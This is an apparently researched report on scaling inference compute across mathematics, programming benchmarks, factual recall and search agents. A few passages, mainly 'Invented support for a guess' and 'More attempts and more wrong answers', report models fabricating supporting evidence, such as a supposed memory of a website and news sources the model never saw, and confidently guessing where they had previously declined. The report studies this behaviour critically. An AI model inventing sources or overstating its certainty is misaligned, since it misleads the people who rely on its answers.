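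MAGENTA scored 100% on the 2025 and 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament, 93 problems in all, with each of four reasoning models. The average gain over the same model working alone was 8.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 25.8 for the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B. The smaller model gained more partly because it had more room to improve. It also had help from other, larger models, so its gain doesn't come only from extra compute. The final answers are not fully certain, because the judge could accept a Lean statement that differs from the question.

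With K2-Horizon-7B as its reasoner, MAGENTA also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In h1, which starts from statements already written in Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all six, at a cost of just over $8 per problem for Sol and $54 for Gemini. When Sol could take up to 200 turns between reflections, it solved the set in 160 minutes, compared with the nine hours that human contestants get.

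### The compute behind famous proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities have verified the proof.

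Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing the work used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The title's claim is plausible, but the post gives no figures to support it. If a line of Lean averages ten tokens and Claude wrote every line, the final text would be about 170 million tokens, not counting reasoning or failed attempts. But a program may have generated some of the lines, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively.

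Human guidance also makes it hard to treat this proof as a point on a capability curve. Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge combined two ideas from a simpler setting and identified where they might apply to the real problem, and Claude then made a lot of further progress. With a different guide, Claude might have needed much more compute or might never have reached the proof.

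In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Moalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's account that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. If each agent wrote ten tokens per second, together they would have written about 30 billion tokens. The effort still took slightly less elapsed time than the longest successful h1 run, in which a single agent worked on one algebra problem for 95 hours. OpenAI used the extra compute to run thousands of agents in parallel, which shared their findings.

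## When does programming gain from more computation?

Programming gains from more computation when a model can find out what is wrong with its code and has enough compute left to fix it. Under those conditions, a model can keep making progress for up to a billion tokens. The gains end much sooner when the tests it can run don't cover what the user wanted. Software tests cover only particular inputs, so it matters who chose those inputs and who knows the right outputs.

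| Task | What the model can check while it works | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | Example cases, its own test inputs and a limited number of official submissions | The organisers' hidden tests |
| Repair to an existing project | The project's existing tests and any that the model writes | Hidden tests that developers wrote for the repair |
| Rebuilding a whole program | The original program's output on any input | An exact match with the original on visible and hidden tests |

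### Contest problems

In a programming contest, participants write short programs that solve precisely stated puzzles within limits on time and memory. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote about 100,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted ten. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made AlphaCode comparable to the top 54% of participants on the contest site Codeforces. Its successor wrote up to a million programs per problem and beat 85% of participants. Better models needed far fewer programs, and OpenAI's o3 reached gold-medal level at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school students, with about 1,000 per problem.

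The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants earn part of the points by solving easier versions, called subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Samadi and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b write up to 5,000 candidate programs for each subtask of the 2025 contest. Their software ran the candidates on 100 inputs, produced by generators that the model had also written, and grouped those with identical outputs. The model then compared one candidate from each group with candidates from other groups, and the software submitted programs from the groups that won most often. This method scored 332 out of 600 with 50 candidates per subtask and 447 with 5,000, just above the gold threshold of 438.

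The extra candidates were useful only because of the selection. Submissions picked at random from the same 5,000 candidates scored 300 points, less than the full method achieved with 50 candidates. Submissions chosen for having the longest reasoning scored 277. Selection also took a lot of compute, since the comparisons used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs. As the number of candidates grew, the submitted programs fell further behind the best ones available.

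Official feedback can help with this selection. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) tested two NVIDIA models on the 2025 IOI, Nano-CC with 3 billion active weights and Ultra-CC with 55 billion. In each of up to five rounds, the model wrote 200 candidates per problem, and the software submitted ten that differed from one another. The next round's prompt included the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs.

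| Model | What increased | Score before | Score after | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Candidates, 50 to 5,000 | 332 | 447 | 57 |
| Nano-CC | Rounds, 1 to 5 | 361 | 468 | 154 |
| Ultra-CC | Rounds, 1 to 5 | 344 | 502 | 226 |

The rounds appear to use compute far better, but they also raised the number of submissions from 10 to 50 per problem, whereas gpt-oss-120b could always make 50. If Ultra-CC could have submitted all 200 programs from a single batch, it would have scored 505 on average, almost exactly what it reached after five rounds. Nano-CC would have scored 461. This suggests that five rounds of feedback were worth about as much as a perfect verifier applied to one batch.

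On the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), scores leveled off sooner. Ultra-CC went from solving 9.0 of the 12 problems to solving 9.6 in two rounds and gained nothing in the next three. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's pass-or-fail verdicts gave the model less feedback than the IOI's subtask scores. That is plausible, but Ultra-CC had solved three-quarters of the problems in the first round, and the two or three left at the end may have been too hard for it.

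The same team ran Ultra-CC on the 2026 IOI problems live but unofficially. The system followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but used up to 760 GPUs. It scored 535 points, against 498 for the best human contestant. To fit in more attempts, the team used a compressed version of the model that generated tokens 3.7 times as fast, but compression lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The team also raised the number of candidates in the last round from 200 to 1,000. Five later runs with the usual 200 averaged 522 points and ranged from 495 to 546, so the larger last round did not clearly help.

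The strongest models now have little room to improve on contest problems. The open model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the olympiad-level problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in single attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals.

### Repairs to existing projects

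In a repair task, the model receives a real project and a user's description of a bug or missing feature. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such issues from GitHub, a site where developers share code. In *Thinking Longer, Not Larger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model to reason at length about these issues. It resolved 37.6% of them in one attempt and 46.0% with a budget of eight attempts. At that rate, each tenfold increase in attempts would multiply the odds of success by about 1.5, which is similar to the gain in AISI's tests of mathematics and software.

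The method narrowed down the options at several stages. First, a trained scoring model kept the most promising guesses about which files mattered and where the fault was. The main model then wrote several patches (sets of changes to the code), and the software tested them with the project's existing tests and a short program the model had written to try to reproduce the bug. A second scoring model chose between patches that did equally well.

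On a sample of 100 issues, this full method improved steadily as the number of attempts rose from one to two, four and eight. When the researchers relied on running the code alone and broke ties at random, the success rate fell at eight attempts. Using the second scoring model to break ties removed this fall. The researchers suggest that the tests covered too little and let wrong patches through. But if the attempts are independent, wrong patches that pass should make the success rate level off rather than fall, so with only 100 issues, part of the fall may be chance.

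Longer reasoning and more attempts helped with different issues. Ma and colleagues sorted the issues into five levels by how many leading systems had solved them. With extra attempts, success rose on the four easier levels but fell slightly on the hardest. On the hardest level, the model trained on long reasoning solved about six times as many issues as a version trained on short reasoning. The two versions learned from different teacher models, so reasoning length may not be the only cause, but the result is consistent with a task where the model has to identify an unfamiliar fault in each attempt before it can fix it.

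### Why repair curves flatten

A project's existing tests check whether a patch has broken anything, but they usually don't cover the reported problem, so a patch that changes nothing would pass them all. The model can write its own test for the bug, but it has to guess the correct behaviour.

Suppose a function that adds one year to a date crashes on 29 February. The model changes it to return 28 February, and every test it can run now passes, including its own test for the crash. If the developers wanted 1 March, the patch will fail their hidden test. Another million tokens might help if the project's documentation or a similar function shows which date the developers prefer, but otherwise the model can only guess.

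Model-written tests can also be wrong, so Ding and Zhang (2026) left them out of *SWE-Replay*. They made ten attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified, discarded patches that failed the existing tests and chose among the rest by majority vote. Voting doesn't help if a misleading issue description leads most attempts to the same mistake. In one case, the description pointed to message.py, and ten fresh attempts concentrated on that file, but the fault was in utils.py.

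SWE-Replay tries to prevent this by making attempts less alike. About half the time, it resumes an earlier attempt partway through instead of starting over. It favours points where the model had read an unusual set of files, and steps where it had reasoned at length. In the example, this led the model to utils.py and a correct repair.

The average benefit varied a lot. With Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, the method cut costs by 12% to 17% but raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. With the smaller model Devstral Small 2, on 300 issues in nine programming languages, the success rate rose from 31% to 38% at 9% lower cost. More varied attempts can succeed where additional ordinary attempts would fail because they overlook the right part of the project.

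A single long attempt can also get stuck. McFadyen and colleagues found that models without feedback made 90% of their gain from further answers by the fourth answer on SWE-Bench Pro, and by the 14th on TerminalBench. By the time the gains levelled off on SWE-Bench Pro, the models had either solved the issue or settled on an incorrect patch that passed their own checks. Abandoning good work doesn't explain the early levelling-off, because the models tended to keep a correct patch once they had found one.

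### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation group METR, gives a model much better feedback on much larger tasks. The model has to rebuild one of 25 command-line programs, such as a compression tool or an interpreter for a programming language. It can't see the source code or use the internet, but it gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input and see the output. A separate tool runs the new program on all the visible tests without ending the attempt.

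A model reimplementing a program can run the original on any input, such as an empty file, and copy the result. It can therefore create any number of new tests with known correct answers. A model repairing a project doesn't have this source of correct answers.

The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides 34% of them on average, so a model can't pass by storing the answers to the visible ones. The final tests run in a separate environment without the original, which prevents the new program from calling it.

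When a program must pass every test, spending longer on finding rare errors can make the difference between failure and success. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 14% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7's best attempts at rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. These attempts count as failures under the strict standard, though Epoch AI considers them near-perfect.

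A gotree run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped this run after about half an hour if spending was fairly even. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The original study allowed a billion tokens per attempt on small and medium programs and set no limit on the large ones. AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

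When the full benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The biggest successes therefore required a large budget, but a large budget wasn't sufficient, because the older models couldn't use one as effectively.

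The models had probably seen the code of these open-source programs in training, which may have raised their scores. But memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had memorised.

### Which programming tasks keep gaining

Coding tasks differ in how much they gain from more inference compute. In AISI's tests, TerminalBench scores were still rising at the token cap, while SWE-Bench Pro scores had nearly levelled off. A more useful guide is whether the model can find out the correct output for inputs beyond those it was given. In MirrorCode, it can run the original program. In a programming contest, it can often write a slow but simple solution and check its main solution against it on small inputs. When repairing code, it can run its patch on any input but may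 not know what the result should be. AISI likewise finds that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

Feedback is also more useful when it shows partial progress. A program that solves four out of five subtasks is a good starting point for the next attempt, but pass-or-fail feedback doesn't distinguish it from one that solves none.

Tasks with many parts can also benefit from a large compute budget, because each finished part brings the model closer to the end, while a ten-line patch may be complete after a few hundred thousand tokens. But extra compute won't complete a task if the model can't do one of the steps, as with the hardest repair issues and the most complex MirrorCode programs.

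None of these studies changed one such feature while keeping the others fixed, so the separate effect of each feature is uncertain. Still, the studies suggest that making an existing program faster should keep benefiting from more compute for a long time, because the old version supplies the correct outputs and a timer can measure every improvement. They also suggest that the gains from compute should level off early when building an app from a loosely worded request, even if the app is large, because only the person who asked for it knows whether it does what they wanted.

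## Why does longer reasoning add few facts?

A model that answers without search or documents can only use what training stored in its weights. Longer reasoning can combine stored facts, but it can't supply a missing one, and in tests it often made models guess more often. When a model can search, each search may bring in new evidence, so more computation can help it find an obscure fact. One search system gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than models gained on difficult mathematics or software in AISI's tests.

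### Fourteen models without search

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from its weights alone. They used three benchmarks:

- SimpleQA has short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.
- FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into a search engine, such as which hockey stadium in India is the highest.
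- FRAMES has questions that need several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in three ways. For OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, they changed the effort setting. For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they changed the thinking budget, which guides how many tokens the model uses for reasoning. For five small open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

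The researchers instructed most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions under that instruction, so the researchers omitted the instruction for those two. Another model graded each reply as correct, incorrect or declined, and human graders disagreed with it on only 2 of 300 replies.

Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its reasoning and gained less than 2 points. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort. They gained nothing more at high effort, although their reasoning more than doubled again.

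The two Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception. They gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. Their reasoning often ended before producing an answer at the smallest budgets.

Taking a majority vote among 15 answers did little better. With o3-mini, it used over 15 times as many tokens as a single answer and was no more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, by 4 points on SimpleQA.

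Most of these models date from 2025, but newer ones show a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book benchmark. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Artificial Analysis publishes results at several effort settings, and the table compares neighbouring settings.

| Model | Accuracy at the lower setting | Accuracy at the next setting up |
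|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.4% (low) | 38.9% (medium) |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% (high) | 57% (extra high) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% (extra high) | 67% (maximum) |

Raising the effort setting by one step added 1 or 2 points, whereas GPT-5.5 scored at least 17 points more than GPT-5 at the settings shown. Going from the lowest setting to the highest may add more. Still, the comparison fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that more effort didn't help GPT-5.4 recall old basketball scores.

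A model's size affects what it can recall much more than longer reasoning does. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested whether models could give every account of a fact on which sources disagree. Open models with fewer than 10 billion weights did so for 5.5% of questions on average, while the best model with more than a trillion weights did so for 52.4%.

### More attempts and more wrong answers

Accuracy stayed flat, but the number of wrong answers often rose. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b when each model did over eight times as much reasoning.

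Nearly all of these errors came from questions that the model had previously declined, including 95% of the new wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, gave fewer wrong answers after longer reasoning, but mostly because they declined more often. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it declined in 93% of cases and answered correctly in 7%. Majority voting also reduced wrong answers, mainly because the models declined more questions.

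Zhao and colleagues leave open why longer reasoning makes many models more willing to answer. One possible reason is how developers train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, and a model trained to do well on such tests learns to guess.

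The same scoring doesn't penalize the extra wrong answers that longer reasoning can produce. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. After longer reasoning, it gets 41 right and 45 wrong, and declines 14. Its accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but the share of questions it answers wrongly has risen from 20% to 45%.

AA-Omniscience therefore also has a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. How often a model answers also affects comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines fewer of these questions than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of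 error.

### Invented support for a guess

Zhao and colleagues also read gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning and found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for AI. The correct answer was 1993. At low effort, the model considered several years between 2009 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it settled on 2005 and then produced support for that year, including a supposed memory of the list of fellows on the society's website.

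Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked for the amount of a bail bond, which was $3,000. With a budget of 256 tokens, it declined to answer. With 512, its reasoning summary cited CNN and the *New York Times* as agreeing on $2 million, although the model had no access to either.

The timing of wrong answers on SimpleQA is weaker evidence for confirmation bias than Zhao and colleagues suggest. The wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at low effort, but only 17% of the way through at high effort. However, the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. The invented sources are better evidence, though they come from a small number of transcripts.

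### Why reasoning can't add information

An invented memory can raise a model's confidence, but it contains no information about the true answer. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that would let anyone work them out. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

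The theorem measures information in bits. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates, so three bits reduce eight candidates to one. Let A be the right answer, W the trained model's weights, T everything the model writes while working on the question, and R its final answer. I(A; W) is the number of bits that the weights hold about the answer. The argument has three steps:

1. Training may have included text that mentions A. Anything the weights hold about A entered at that stage, because they no longer change.
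2. Each token the model writes depends only on the question, the weights, the earlier tokens and chance. The true answer can affect the text only through the weights, so the text can't hold more information about A than the weights do.
3. The model forms its final answer from that text, so the answer can't hold more information about A than the text does.

In symbols, for a given question,

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; W).

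According to the data-processing inequality in information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. This limit applies to one long chain of reasoning, a thousand separate attempts, a vote among them, or a model checking its own work, regardless of how many tokens the model generates.

### A birthday among 36,500 dates

A second result, Fano's inequality, turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely candidates, then

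accuracy ≤ (I(A; W) + 1) / log₂ m.

Suppose a model has to name a stranger's exact date of birth, which could be any day in a century. Ignoring leap days, there are 36,500 candidates, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 36,500, or about 15.2 bits. If the weights hold no information about this person, accuracy is at most (0 + 1)/15.2, or about 6.6%. If they hold 5 bits, accuracy is at most (5 + 1)/15.2, or about 40%.

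The first of these limits, 6.6%, is loose by a factor of about 2,400, because a blind guess would be right once in 36,500 tries. The gap comes from the extra 1 in the formula, which allows a full bit for the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. That uncertainty is close to zero when the answer is almost certainly wrong.

The formula also doesn't account for how the information is spread across people. A model that can narrow everyone's date of birth to a window of about three years has 5 bits per person, but guesses the exact day only about once in 1,100 tries. A model that has stored a third of the dates exactly and nothing about the rest also has about 5 bits per person on average, but gets 33% right. The inequality gives both models the same 40% limit on accuracy.

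If there is a limit on how many questions a model can get right, the minimum number it gets wrong rises as it answers more of them. A model that can get at most 40% of all questions right but answers 60% must get at least 20% wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 90%, that minimum rises to 50%. The theorem doesn't imply that longer reasoning will make the model answer more often.

The theorem also doesn't fully explain the flat results in the experiments, because nobody measured how much the 14 models had stored about each answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that switching reasoning on can widen what models recall, so models can hold facts that they don't produce immediately. The experiments suggest that a few hundred tokens of reasoning usually recover about as much as several thousand do. The theorem shows that no amount of reasoning could recover more than the weights contain.

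### Why mathematics is different

The theorem doesn't stop models from working out new results in mathematics, because it assumes that the question leaves many answers possible. That is true of a question about a stranger's birthday, but a question about the millionth decimal digit of pi already determines the answer, so a model that doesn't know the digit lacks computation rather than information.

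Standard information theory does not capture this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the digit of pi was never uncertain. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defined a measure of the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. Computation can increase this usable information, even though the data-processing inequality rules out such an increase in standard information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also argues that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

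An encrypted message is another example. Someone who has the message and enough time to try every key may already have all the information needed to determine the original text, but they can't use the text until they have found the right key.

Many factual questions need both recall and reasoning, which is why FRAMES scores rose a little for some models. One question is who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only as far as moving her birth from 1961 to 1958 before answering Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also calculated that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The model had already learned when Wilson was in office and needed the extra tokens only to apply that knowledge.

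Of the FRAMES questions this model stopped answering wrongly after the same increase in budget, it answered 71.5% correctly and declined to answer the rest. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, where most questions need only a single fact.

### Adding search

A search tool can supply facts the model can't recall, such as a person's birthday. The facts available to the model are then limited by what its weights and the searchable documents contain, and more computation lets it read more of those documents.

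Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. In one question, the model has to name an animated film from the 1980s. The clues are that an article from 2023 is about allegory in the film, and that the article's author has the same name as someone who won a certain architecture medal. The benchmark comes with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, according to *CORE* (2026). Some contain the evidence, and others look relevant but don't help.

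With search, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as the model used more compute, and the share of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy did not change even when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

Most of the gain with search came from the model giving more right answers and fewer wrong ones, since the share of questions it declined fell only from 42% to 39%. The test doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of more searching, but the result without search suggests that longer reasoning alone would have added little.

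### Search agents with larger budgets

Newer systems have continued this curve much further. *Argus*, built on a small open model, divides the work between searchers, which look for evidence, and a coordinator. The coordinator records which claims the evidence supports or contradicts, then sends out more searchers to fill the gaps. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) report that its accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions to research on the open web, rose from 55.0% with 0.4 million search tokens per question to 86.2% with 25.6 million.

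Each tenfold increase in tokens raised the score by 17 points and multiplied the odds of success by about 2.5. In AISI's mathematics and software tests, which started from similar scores, the same increase multiplied the odds by only 1.6 or 1.7. The curve showed no sign of levelling off, and the final score was slightly above the 85.9% reported for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of this gain probably comes from the system's design. The lowest score, 55.0%, equals that of a single searcher without the coordinator. Adding the coordinator raised the score to 62.2% with one initial searcher. But going from one initial searcher to 64 added another 24 points.

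Repeating the search and taking a majority vote raises the score much less than Argus does. A vote among eight separate searchers scored 56.2%, barely more than one searcher, while Argus with eight initial searchers scored 74.5%. With a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, voting among eight lowered the score from 64.0% to 60.0%. Zhang and colleagues explain that separate searches often find the same evidence.

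A model can also use extra searches to check each proposed answer against the question. In the film example, finding the film may take dozens of searches, but checking a candidate title against each clue can take just a few. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini split each question into separate conditions and look for evidence on every condition for each proposed answer. Their software then chose the answer with the most confirmed conditions.

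| Search attempts per question | Majority vote | Checking each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 60.5% |
| 12 | nearly flat | 67.5% |
| 16 | nearly flat | 70.0% |

On 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the small model with 12 attempts did better than the full GPT-5. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly doubled the odds of success, although this leaves out the computation spent on checking. The number of conditions that the evidence confirmed was a very good guide to which answer was right. With four attempts, the method chose a right answer in 99% of the cases where at least one had been proposed.

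Checking helps more on some questions than on others. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that on xbench-DeepSearch, a different set of search questions, more searching improved results substantially, while more checking added little. Finding the right answers to these questions may have been harder than recognising them.

A better search engine can replace some of the computation. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested the same agents with different search engines. Better ones raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches the agents made. So the accuracy gained from more compute depends partly on how well the search engine finds relevant documents.

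Some agents can't make good use of a larger budget. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) compared three 30-billion-parameter search agents and found that two became less accurate when they could make many tool calls. The accuracy of the third, whose training gave more credit to useful individual steps, remained stable. An agent also can't find a fact that isn't in any document it can open. Zhang and colleagues note that this limits Argus when the relevant pages are missing from the web or behind a paywall.

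## When does thinking recover a fact the model already holds?

Thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can recover a fact that is stored in the model's weights but that the model doesn't recall from the question alone. In a test on facts from Wikipedia, leading models failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and thinking recovered roughly half of those. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few hundred tokens, which would explain why Zhao and colleagues saw so little gain when they made models reason for longer. Capping thinking at a few thousand tokens per question would probably reduce ordinary recall very little.

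### Stored facts and reachable facts

A model may fail to answer a factual question because its weights don't hold the fact, or because they hold it but the model fails to produce it, much as a person can have a name on the tip of their tongue. Thinking can recover the fact only in the second case, but an accuracy score counts both as wrong answers.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test to tell these cases apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. It covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original paragraph up to the answer. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, with thinking switched off so it couldn't work out the answer.

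The researchers then asked four questions about the fact without the paragraph, two in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted a fact as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly more often than not. They tested 13 models with thinking on and off and collected eight answers to every prompt, for a total of about 4.5 million answers.

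| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Stored but not known | Not stored | Share of unreached facts that thinking recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 4% |

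The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This gap suggests that most of the recovered facts weren't lucky guesses. The Gemma models, which weren't trained to think and were only told to reason step by step, recovered much less. Their answers also became less consistent, while the answers of the models trained to think became more consistent.

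The figures understate how often a model would recall a fact when asked a single question, because the model has to answer all four questions correctly. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The figures may also overstate how much models usually store, because developers are very likely to train on Wikipedia, and a paragraph about a band contains clues that a bare question doesn't.

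Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages (94.5%) as from the most-visited fifth (99.5%). But without thinking, it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on questions in the original direction.

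Reversed questions were barely harder when the models could choose from four options. The models had evidently learned the link in both directions but couldn't always produce the answer without the options.

### How thinking brings a fact out

*Thinking to Recall* compares the same model with thinking on and off, so the weights are identical. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question from each of three models. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which contains simple questions such as who wrote a certain book.

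Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gap often widened with more attempts, and with many attempts thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified. If thinking only made likely answers likelier, a model without it should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Breaking a question into parts can't explain much of the gain, since about 90% of these questions need only one fact, and the more complex ones gained no more than the rest.

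Thinking can help a model recall a fact partly because each extra token gives it more computation before it answers. Researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", which carries no information, repeated until it was as long as the original.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
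| Meaningless phrase, repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Repeating the meaningless phrase produced more than three-quarters of the gain from normal thinking, although the last row leaves out a few questions. Some of that gain may come from switching the model into its thinking mode, which its training may favour. But writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it, so length matters too. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and declined at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.

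The other cause is priming, in which recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking, but when it could think, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. To test whether such facts help by themselves, the researchers extracted them from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. The model still named the right king. Across both sets of questions, these lists of facts helped clearly more than meaningless text of the same length.

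A model can also prime itself by working through a subject's categories. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models what medical codes stand for. To identify code 57.95, a reasoning model found the right chapter, then the range 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, replacing a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right description for 54% of codes when it answered at once and 72% when prompted to work through the hierarchy. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1, scored 78% without that instruction.

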